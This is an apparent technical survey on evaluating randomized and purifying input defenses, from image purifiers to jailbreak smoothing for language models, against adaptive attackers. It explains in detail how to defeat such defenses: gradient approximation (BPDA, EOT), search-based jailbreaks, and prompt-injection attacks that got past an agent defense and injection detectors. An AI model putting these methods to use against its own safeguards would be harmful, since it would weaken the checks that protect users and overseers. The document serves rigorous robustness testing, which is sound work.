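# Evaluating Randomized and Purifying Input Defenses Against Adaptive Attackers

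## How randomized and purifying input defenses work

Randomized and purifying input defenses alter each input before a machine learning model processes it, to destroy any changes an attacker made so that the model would fail. Some apply a randomly chosen change, such as resizing an image or swapping characters in a prompt. Others rebuild the input with a generative model, which is intended to remove the attacker's changes. The defended model usually stays unchanged.

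### Attacks through the input

Much of the early work on these attacks concerned image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The modification is often too small to notice. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that a standard network labels correctly. After faint changes to its pixels, the network labels it a chihuahua, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

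Attacks on language models usually target the model's alignment. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) uses "aligned" to describe models that should be "helpful and harmless". Such a model should answer its users and avoid causing harm, which in practice means refusing some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around those restrictions. (A prompt injection is a different attack, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf.) *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines the jailbreaker's task as finding a prompt $P$ for which $JB(LLM(P)) = 1$, where the judge $JB$ returns 1 if the response is objectionable and 0 if it is not. The judge can be a search for a telltale phrase, a second language model, a trained classifier or a person.

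An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Someone who replays attacks prepared against an undefended model is not adaptive, however strong those attacks originally were.

### The defended model

An undefended model $f$ computes $f(x)$ on an input $x$, and a defended one computes $f(t(x))$, where $t$ alters the input. A stochastic preprocessing defense draws a new random $t$ each time it processes an input, so the same $x$ can produce different outputs on two runs. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write $t_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the random values, such as the angle of a rotation. Many defenses run the model several times and return the majority vote. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, instead average the model's scores and define the defended classifier as the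 expectation $F(x) = E[f(t(x))]$. That classifier is deterministic even though $t$ is random, but a defender can only approximate it with a finite number of runs.

Suppose the attacked penguin photograph is 299 pixels square. Xie and colleagues' defense resizes it to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads the edges with zeros up to 331 pixels, splitting the padding at random between left and right and between top and bottom. The classifier receives one of 12,528 possible results. The attacker computed the pixel changes for the original grid, but resizing moves those values and blends them with their neighbors, so the network may return "king penguin" again.

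An attacker's prompt might consist of a forbidden request followed by a string of odd characters that an optimization program has found to suppress the model's refusal. A defense might make ten copies of the prompt, replace a tenth of the characters in each at random, and send all ten to the model. These changes usually stop the string from working, but the request still reads as a sentence with typing errors, so the model can recognize and refuse it. If the judge finds that most of the ten responses are harmless, the user receives one of the harmless ones.

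### Four families of defense

**Random image transformations** include resizing, padding, rotation and added noise. Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attack which takes many small steps against one network overfits to that network, so a modest shift of the pixels should break it. They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that their networks classified correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong iterative method, cut the undefended Inception-v3 network's accuracy from 100% to 0%. With random transformation layers in front, the network classified 96.9% of the same attacked images correctly. A cruder one-step attack worked better against the layers, leaving accuracy between 52% and 65%, depending on its strength. These attackers did not know about the layers. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about them and prepared for one fixed pattern or a set of patterns, but dismissed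 optimizing against all 12,528 patterns as computationally impossible. An attacker can instead average gradients over a sample of random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Later defenses added more randomness. For example, BaRT, which Gao and colleagues discuss, uses 25 kinds of transformation with random settings for each.

**Generative purifiers** replace the image with a similar one that has high probability under a model of clean images. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found that a PixelCNN, a network that assigns probabilities to images pixel by pixel, gave attacked images much lower probability than clean ones, even when people could barely see the change. Their defense, *PixelDefend*, looks for the most probable image whose pixels all lie within a set distance of the input. An exact search is infeasible, so it goes through the pixels in order and picks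 the most likely permitted value for each. It makes no random draw, so an attacker faces the same $t$ every time. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a short vector $z$ into an image. It searches for the $z$ that minimizes $\|G(z) - x\|^2$ and gives the classifier $G(z)$ instead of $x$. This defense is randomized because the search starts from several random points. The experiments used small grayscale images of digits and clothing, a much easier setting than photographs.

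The best-known purifier of recent years uses a diffusion model, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, define as a generative model that learns to invert a process of gradual noising. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which first adds noise to the attacked image $x_{adv}$:

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{a_\tau}\,x_{adv} + \sqrt{1-a_\tau}\,\eta$$

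Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $a_\tau$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the timestep $\tau$ grows, so a later timestep means more noise and less image. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attacker's pattern without wiping out the object that the classifier has to recognize. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but this bound is never smaller than the attacker's own perturbation, so it limits the damage that purification can do without guaranteeing robustness. The technique has spread beyond images, and Alotaibi and Ahmed list three diffusion-based defenses for text classifiers and one for a language model that also takes images.

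**Randomized smoothing** also adds noise, but it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns whichever class $f$ most often assigns to copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation shorter than

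$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Length here is the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the winning label, the radius is about 0.64.

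In the two-class case, a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the noisy copies by a distance of $\|\delta\|$. Among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability $p_A$ before the shift, the one whose probability for that label falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Even that classifier still gives the label with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $R$. The proof does not depend on how $f$ works or what the attacker knows, so the guarantee also covers adaptive attackers.

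Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a lower bound from many noisy runs and accepts a small chance of error. The base classifier must also be accurate under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The certificate applies only to the vote within the certified radius, not to a single noisy run of $f$.

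**Prompt perturbation and rewriting** apply the same idea to text. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes smoothing for prompts as three steps: perturb several copies of the prompt, aggregate the outputs (usually by majority vote), and respond. The designs differ mainly in the perturbation. SmoothLLM changes random characters, and erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt. Character changes work well against optimized strings but make ordinary prompts harder for the model to answer, so *Semantic Smoothing* proposes transformations that preserve meaning. Unlike an adversarial image, a jailbreak written in fluent language works through its meaning, so a rewrite that preserves meaning for honest users may also preserve the attack.

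### The appeal to developers

The main alternative to an input defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked inputs during training and teach the model to handle them. This takes a lot of computation, and Nie and colleagues point out that most versions protect only against the kind of attack used in training. In principle, an input defense avoids both problems. Song and colleagues presented PixelDefend as a way to protect models already in use, and Samangouei and colleagues described Defense-GAN as an add-on for any classifier. The case for input defenses is even stronger for language models, because many are available only through a company's interface, where an outside developer can send prompts and read answers but cannot access the weights. Robey and colleagues therefore list compatibility among the properties that a jailbreak defense needs.

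According to Gao and colleagues, defenses with a lot of randomness still require fine-tuning the model on transformed inputs, or it becomes too inaccurate to use. But a wrapper that needs little or no training and stops nearly every attack in a standard collection is appealing, and Xie and colleagues' results against the Carlini-Wagner attack show how good a defense can look in such a test.

### Projected gradient descent and the basic scores

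To test a classifier properly one needs an attack that searches for the worst permitted input. The standard choice for images is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{i}), y)\right)\right)$$

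The loss $L$ is large when the model's output is far from the correct label $y$. Its gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the attack moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the image back into the set of allowed changes $S$ around the original. Often $S$ limits each pixel's change to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, commonly 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The attack repeats this for a chosen number of steps, often from several random starting points.

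Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which persuaded them that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. That evidence came from ordinary differentiable networks. Against a defended model, the attacker needs the gradient of $f(t(x))$, where the preprocessor $t$ may be random or have no usable gradient. EOT handles the randomness. When the gradient is unusable, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass and uses a differentiable stand-in to compute the gradient.

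Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the defended model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Some papers use a different denominator for robust accuracy. Gao and colleagues, for example, count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. A defense with 84% clean and 55% robust accuracy would score about 65% on their definition, so figures are comparable only between papers that use the same one. For jailbreaks, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which Robey and colleagues define as the fraction of attacked prompts whose responses the judge marks as jailbreaks. An ASR means little without knowing which judge was used and how many attempts were made per target.

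### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Hill and colleagues tested their purifier against attacks that ignored it and attacks that accounted for it. The purifier moves an image through 1,500 small noisy steps, guided by a generative model that favors realistic images. Without it, their classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. With the purifier, clean accuracy was 84.1%. When they ran PGD on the classifier alone and then passed the attacked images through the purifier, robust accuracy was 78.9%. It fell to 54.9% when they attacked the whole system with BPDA and EOT. The defense and the budget were the same in both tests, so 24 points of the apparent robustness had depended on the attacker ignoring the purifier. The 54.9% is still higher than the 45.8% they list for the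 adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but it is an upper limit because a better attack could lower it further.

PixelDefend's developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a plain classifier against perturbations of up to about 8/255. They thought attacking through the purifier itself was impractical, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack built for PixelDefend that cut accuracy to 9%.

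*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has repeated the mistake. Developers commonly test a defense against a fixed list of known jailbreaks, or run a generic attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues fitted their attacks to each of 12 defenses, not all of which alter the input, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A low score on the fixed list had shown only that the defense blocked prompts that weren't designed to get past it.

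How much an attacker can adapt depends on their access. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who can only send a limited number of queries. They found no evidence that stochastic preprocessing helps against an attacker with white-box access, who knows the model's weights and how the defense works. The only exception they allow is the certificate from randomized smoothing.

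## Stating the claim and what the attacker knows

A test can refute the claim that a defense is "robust to jailbreaks" only if the developer has stated what the attacker knows and can do. Otherwise, if a tester gets a harmful answer on the four-hundredth attempt, the developer can reply that no real user gets four hundred attempts, or that the tester should not have had the model's weights. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the weights.

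Developers sometimes limit what a defense is supposed to resist only after someone breaks it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes such a case involving Sabre, a defense against adversarial examples. Sabre's developers responded to the attack by arguing that an "adaptive" evaluation meant running a fixed set of attacks and reporting the worst result, and that attacks which ignore gradients were out of scope. They had not stated in their original paper that the defense was meant to resist only the attacks tested there.

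A testable claim names a set of attacks and a number. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, the claim is that

$$\mathrm{ASR}(a) \le r \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A}.$$

One permitted attack with a success rate above $r$ refutes it, while any number of failed attacks only leave it standing. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues write the same idea as a worst-case loss:

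$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker picks the image $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ that gives the highest loss, and the expectation averages that loss over images. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is the error rate under the best possible attack. Testers usually can't compute the maximum, so they approximate it with the strongest attack they can find.

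The limits also apply to the tester. If a developer claims robustness to changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds under another distance measure may reveal a practical weakness, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break.

### The parts of a threat model

The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. On ImageNet, which has many similar classes, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so a claim to stop every misclassification is stronger than a claim to stop only targeted ones. In malware detection, often the only error that matters is a malicious program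 passing as harmless. For a jailbreak, the goal has to include the list of requests and the judge.

The permitted changes are easiest to state for images, where a distance metric and a budget $\epsilon$ are enough. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a poor match for real threats, but they expect a model that fails under small pixel changes to fail under more realistic ones too. Text has no equally natural budget. A jailbreaker can write anything the input box accepts, so the claim should specify a maximum length and which parts of the input the attacker controls. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker controls a web page or an email but not the user's request.

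Terms like "gray-box" don't specify exactly what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists the kinds of knowledge separately: the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and data, the randomness at test time, and whether the attacker can query the model and what the queries return. It recommends granting the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. For an input defense, the defense's code needs a separate entry, because a company might put a secret filter in front of a model whose weights are public, or a published filter in front of a secret model.

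Most claims about randomized defenses don't state precisely enough what the attacker knows about the randomness. If a defense rotates each image by a random angle, the attacker may not know that it rotates images at all, may know that every angle from −90 to 90 degrees is equally likely, or may know that the next image will be rotated by 37 degrees. White-box access normally means that the attacker knows the distribution but not the draw. Some evaluations also reveal the draw. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) do this by giving the attacker the random generator and its seed, though they concede that this may be less practical.

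Feedback can come from the defense as well as from the model. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors that screen prompts for injections, their search received the detector's confidence score and its decision to flag or pass each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them. A claim limited to attackers who see only the final answer would not cover this attack. The number of queries is a separate limit, and it must be clear from the claim whether resubmitting the same input counts as a new query. Computing power makes a poor limit because an attacker can buy more of it.

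A claim also needs a figure for performance on ordinary tasks, because a system can block every attack by refusing every request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) compared several defenses for AI agents, which are language models that call tools such as email or a bank transfer. One defense, a filter that restricts which tools the agent may use, cut the attack success rate to 0% on Llama-3.3-70B, but the agent completed only about 4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75% without the filter.

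### Levels of access to a language model

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe the model's internal states and can compute gradients. At the second level, the attacker can send any input and see the scores that the model assigns to possible outputs, but not the weights. At the third, the attacker sees only the generated text. Access to scores helps an automated search a lot, because they can show that a change to the prompt made a refusal less likely even when the model still refuses and the text of the refusal looks the same.

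Each level includes the ones below it. An attacker who can compute gradients can ignore them and use only the loss, as *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* points out in reply to Sabre's developers. So a defense that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who see only text, but the reverse does not hold. The failure of one gradient attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, so a "white-box evaluation" consisting of one gradient attack may be less demanding than a good text-only evaluation.

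These levels describe access to the model, but not what the attacker knows about the defense. Other definitions combine the two. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a range from white-box (complete access to the model and its defenses) to no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). An attacker who sees only text may still have read the paper that describes the defense, so the term "black-box" doesn't tell us whether the attacker adapts.

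### Kerckhoffs's principle and the two kinds of secret

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a system should not have to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. The correspondents would keep only a key secret, which they could change at will. Security researchers now apply the principle well beyond ciphers. They assume that the attacker knows the design, and they keep secret only what is easy to replace.

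Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a machine learning defense's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A defender may still keep some values secret if there is an efficient way to replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random values drawn afresh for every input satisfy both conditions, provided that the claim lets the attacker know their distribution. A single random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract it from what the system returns and recover the vector.

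A seed, the number from which a random generator produces its draws, is a secret in Kerckhoffs's sense. If it leaks, the defender can pick another and lose almost nothing. But resizing images and padding their edges are part of a defense's design, and replacing them would mean building a new defense and perhaps retraining the model to work with it.

An attacker may be able to learn the design without a leak. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that putting a single preprocessor in front of a classifier made the best query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. Most preprocessors make the system ignore some differences between inputs. Resizing, for instance, discards fine detail, and an attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries on changes that never reach the classifier. But Sitawarin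 and colleagues could identify the preprocessor with a few hundred queries, and attacks that used this knowledge worked as well as attacks on the bare model. Gao and colleagues raise the same problem for random preprocessors. An attacker who has inferred the transformations can average over them on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the range the transformations are drawn from.

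Keeping the seed secret is legitimate, but it may not provide much protection. Guo and colleagues proposed several image defenses in 2018, including one that drops random pixels and fills them in again, and one that rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Their white-box attacks failed, and they called the attacker's ignorance of the random values "particularly crucial". *Obfuscated Gradients* kept those values hidden and gave the attacker only their distribution. The strongest defense's accuracy, originally above 60%, fell to zero at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The patch-based defense may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't fully know how it picks and places the patches, but that claim would depend on keeping the design secret.

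### MELON with and without its secret

Zhu and colleagues' defense, MELON, shows how much a hidden design can contribute. It protects agents from prompt injection by running the agent twice, once normally and once out of outsiders' sight. In the hidden run, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarizing the retrieved material. If both runs try to make a similar tool call, the call probably came from instructions planted in that material, so MELON stops the agent before it acts.

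Zhu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases, using four fixed styles of injection. The average ASR was 0.24% on GPT-4o and 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B, where the undefended agent had an ASR of 28.5%. In their threat model, attackers can plant text in retrieved material but cannot see the language model's inputs and outputs inside the agent. The threat model does not specify whether the attackers know about the second run.

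Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search and reached an attack success rate of 76% on Llama-3.3-70B without giving the attacker any knowledge of the defense. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, the rate was 95%. Hiding the design therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points in this test. Most of the attack's success came from replacing fixed prompts with a search, which secrecy did not prevent.

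The search used feedback from its earlier attempts, but the original threat model doesn't let attackers see the agent's outputs. A defender could fairly object to the 76% figure on these grounds. The objection is weaker against the 95% figure, because someone with the code and a model whose weights are public can build a copy of the agent and practice on it.

Part of MELON's secret can be replaced. Zhu and colleagues tried four other neutral tasks on GPT-4o, and the ASR under their most effective injection style stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. A defender could therefore pick the task at random for each run and publish everything except which task was picked. That would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, but the 95% was measured on the published implementation, so it doesn't show how well a randomized version would hold up. To find out, a tester would have to attack that version with full knowledge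 of the task list. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers the details of every defense in the system.

### Attackers with few queries and no gradients

Researchers have made a serious case against always assuming the most powerful attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defenses mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In network intrusion detection, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector,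 and argues that resource-intensive defenses against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

Attackers also get fewer queries in practice than in a laboratory. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that a security system logs its users' queries and can slow down or cut off anyone who looks suspicious. An attack that needs 50,000 queries may be useless against such a system even if it always succeeds eventually.

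Randomness can make those queries less useful. An attacker without gradients can estimate one by comparing the model's scores on two nearby inputs:

$$g(x) = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's objective, computed from the scores, $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the size of the attacker's test step. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to every query. The two scores now differ partly because of the noise, and if $\nu$ is large compared with $\mu$, the attacker learns little about the direction. The paper's upper bound on the number of queries grows with $(\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$. Noise as large as the attacker's step raises this bound about sixfold, and noise five times as large raises it about 65-fold. An upper bound doesn't prove that a clever attacker needs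 that many queries.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight query-based attacks and report that a small amount of noise neutralizes most of them with little loss of accuracy. But the attacker chooses the step size $\mu$, and Qin and colleagues warn that earlier work overestimated how well small noise works by overlooking this. They found that one standard attack almost never failed when $\nu$ and $\mu$ were both 0.01. Larger steps make the gradient estimate cruder, and raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks on ImageNet from about 5% to 23% and 26%. The attacker can also send each input several times and average the scores, though halving the noise this way takes four times as many queries. A majority vote does some of that averaging for the attacker, which is one reason Qin and colleagues add noise only once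 per query.

Attackers can find adversarial examples without gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that needs only the model's final decision. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and gradually shrinks the alteration. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) produced targeted adversarial examples for Google's commercial image-recognition service. For malware, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the point about real attackers by assuming one who tries random changes and keeps the best, in a search otherwise much like the gradient-guided one.

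The evidence supports the claim that fresh noise lowers the success rate of an attacker who sees only scores or labels and can send at most a stated number of queries. It doesn't support a claim that relies on the attacker not knowing how the defense works. A company can enforce a query limit and notice when someone exceeds it, but it has no comparable way to stop people from learning the design. The attacker in a limited-access test should therefore know the design and the noise distribution, and should be free to change the step size or average the results of repeated queries. The claim no longer holds if the weights leak, or if an attacker can evade the query limit by opening more accounts.

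### Rewriting a vague claim

Clearpane is a hypothetical product that protects a model that answers questions about images. For each question, it adds noise to the image and rebuilds it with a diffusion model, while a second language model paraphrases the text. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. Its maker advertises that Clearpane "makes vision-language models robust to jailbreaks". Each row of the table supplies a detail missing from this claim.

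| Part of the claim | Clearpane's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | A harmful answer to one of 200 listed requests; two people decide, using published rules |
| Model weights | The attacker has them |
| Defense's code | The attacker has it, including the purifier and the paraphraser |
| Randomness | The attacker knows the distributions but not the values drawn |
| Feedback | Only the final text from the live system |
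| Queries | At most 500 to the live system per request, including repeats |
| Permitted changes | Any image, and any text of up to 2,000 characters |
| Ordinary use | At least 95% as many correct answers as the bare model on 1,000 harmless questions |

The company can now write: "An attacker who has our model and code and knows how Clearpane draws its random values, but not which values it draws, will get harmful answers to at most 20 of these 200 requests. The attacker may use any image and up to 2,000 characters of text, sees only the final answers, and may send 500 queries per request, including repeats. Two people judge the answers using our published rules. On 1,000 harmless questions, the protected model gives at least 95% as many correct answers as the unprotected one."

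A tester refutes the claim by succeeding on 21 requests within these terms. An attack that needs 600 queries per request does not refute the claim, though customers might still want to know about such an attack. The 500-query limit is less strict than it looks, because an attacker with the weights and the code can test attacks on a private copy, with full gradients and no query limit, and save the live queries for the most promising attempts.

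The entry for permitted changes allows any image, because a jailbreaker chooses what to upload. A budget of 8/255 around an ordinary photograph would have made the claim look like those in the image literature, but it suits a different threat, in which a third party makes a nearly invisible change to someone else's photograph.

If the company offers the model only through its own interface, it could deny the attacker the weights and claim a lower attack success rate. The attacker would still know Clearpane's design and could build an imitation around another model with public weights. The company would have to enforce the 500-query limit across accounts and withdraw the claim if the weights leaked.

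## Computing gradients through a preprocessor

An attacker who has a defense's weights and code, as Clearpane's claim allows, still has to get a useful gradient out of them. PGD needs the gradient of the whole system's loss, $L(f(t(x)), y)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y) = J_t(x)^\top \,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=t(x)}$$

The last factor is the gradient of the model alone, taken at the processed image $z = t(x)$. $J_t(x)$ is the Jacobian of the preprocessor, a table of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. If the Jacobian is zero, random or enormous, PGD either doesn't move or moves in unhelpful directions. The tester then records a high robust accuracy even if there are adversarial images within the budget.

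Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defense's design makes inevitable. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, name masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness, and say that making a defense differentiable is often the hardest step of an attack. They gave AI agents the code of 51 real defenses. The best agent on these, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. Agents have since improved. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defenses, and *Claudini* describes agents that devise new white-box attacks on language models.

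### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defense that rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels usually gives the same output after a tiny change to the input, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary arithmetic can also shatter gradients by accident. Defensive distillation, an early defense, trained a network to be so confident that the computer could no longer calculate its gradients reliably. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) computed the loss from the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, and robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same cause behind zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data, though nobody had built those classifiers to resist attack.

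Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The attacker can compute a gradient, but only for one random draw, and the defense will make a different draw next time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a network many times in a loop, each time on the previous output, as diffusion purifiers do. The chain rule multiplies together one Jacobian per pass. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth each time falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth each time increases almost 14,000-fold.

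BPDA handles shattered gradients, EOT handles stochastic gradients, and reparameterization, a change of variables, handles loops. Many defenses need more than one of these techniques.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Most purifiers aim to return an image that looks like the one they received, so $t(x) \approx x$. If the two were exactly equal, the Jacobian would be the identity matrix and would drop out of the chain rule. The simplest form of BPDA assumes just that:

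$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=t(x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the gradient of the model alone at the preprocessed image, applies that gradient to the unprocessed image, and repeats. Because the gradient ignores the preprocessor, each step is slightly inaccurate, and the attack usually needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

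The general form replaces the preprocessor, or any other awkward layer, with a differentiable function $g$ that behaves like it:

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y) \approx J_g(x)^\top\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=t(x)}$$

The backward pass uses the stand-in $g$, but the forward pass still computes $z$ with the real $t$. Athalye and colleagues tried using the stand-in for both passes. This failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each threshold the value exceeds.

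Thermometer encoding is an example of how to choose $g$. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so its derivative is useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), compared with 50% under the attack that the defense's developers had designed for the encoding.

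The identity is a poor approximation for a preprocessor that moves pixels. If a defense rotates the image by 30 degrees, the gradient at the output refers to pixels that were elsewhere in the input. Rotation has a usable derivative, so the attacker should use it and approximate only the steps that lack one. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) tests a defense whose attacker needs both methods. The defense smooths an image and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. One of its smoothing methods averages only those neighboring pixels whose values lie within a threshold, and that yes-or-no choice has no useful derivative.

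### Expectation over transformation

Against a random preprocessor, the attacker wants an image that does well on average over the draws. The quantity to maximize is the expected loss $E_t[L(f(t(x)),y)]$. Suppose first that the defense picks one of $K$ transformations, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that do not depend on the image. The expected loss is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

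$$\nabla_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, L(f(t_k(x)),y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \nabla_x L(f(t_k(x)),y)$$

So the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The same exchange works for a continuous range of transformations, such as all angles between −90 and 90 degrees, provided that the loss has no jumps. The attacker then estimates the average from $n$ random draws:

$$\nabla_x E_t[L(f(t(x)),y)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

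The typical error of this estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many draws halves the error. The attacker should make new draws at every step, because an attack that reuses the same few may work only against those. PGD must also average the gradients before taking the sign, since the sign discards the magnitude of each draw's gradient.

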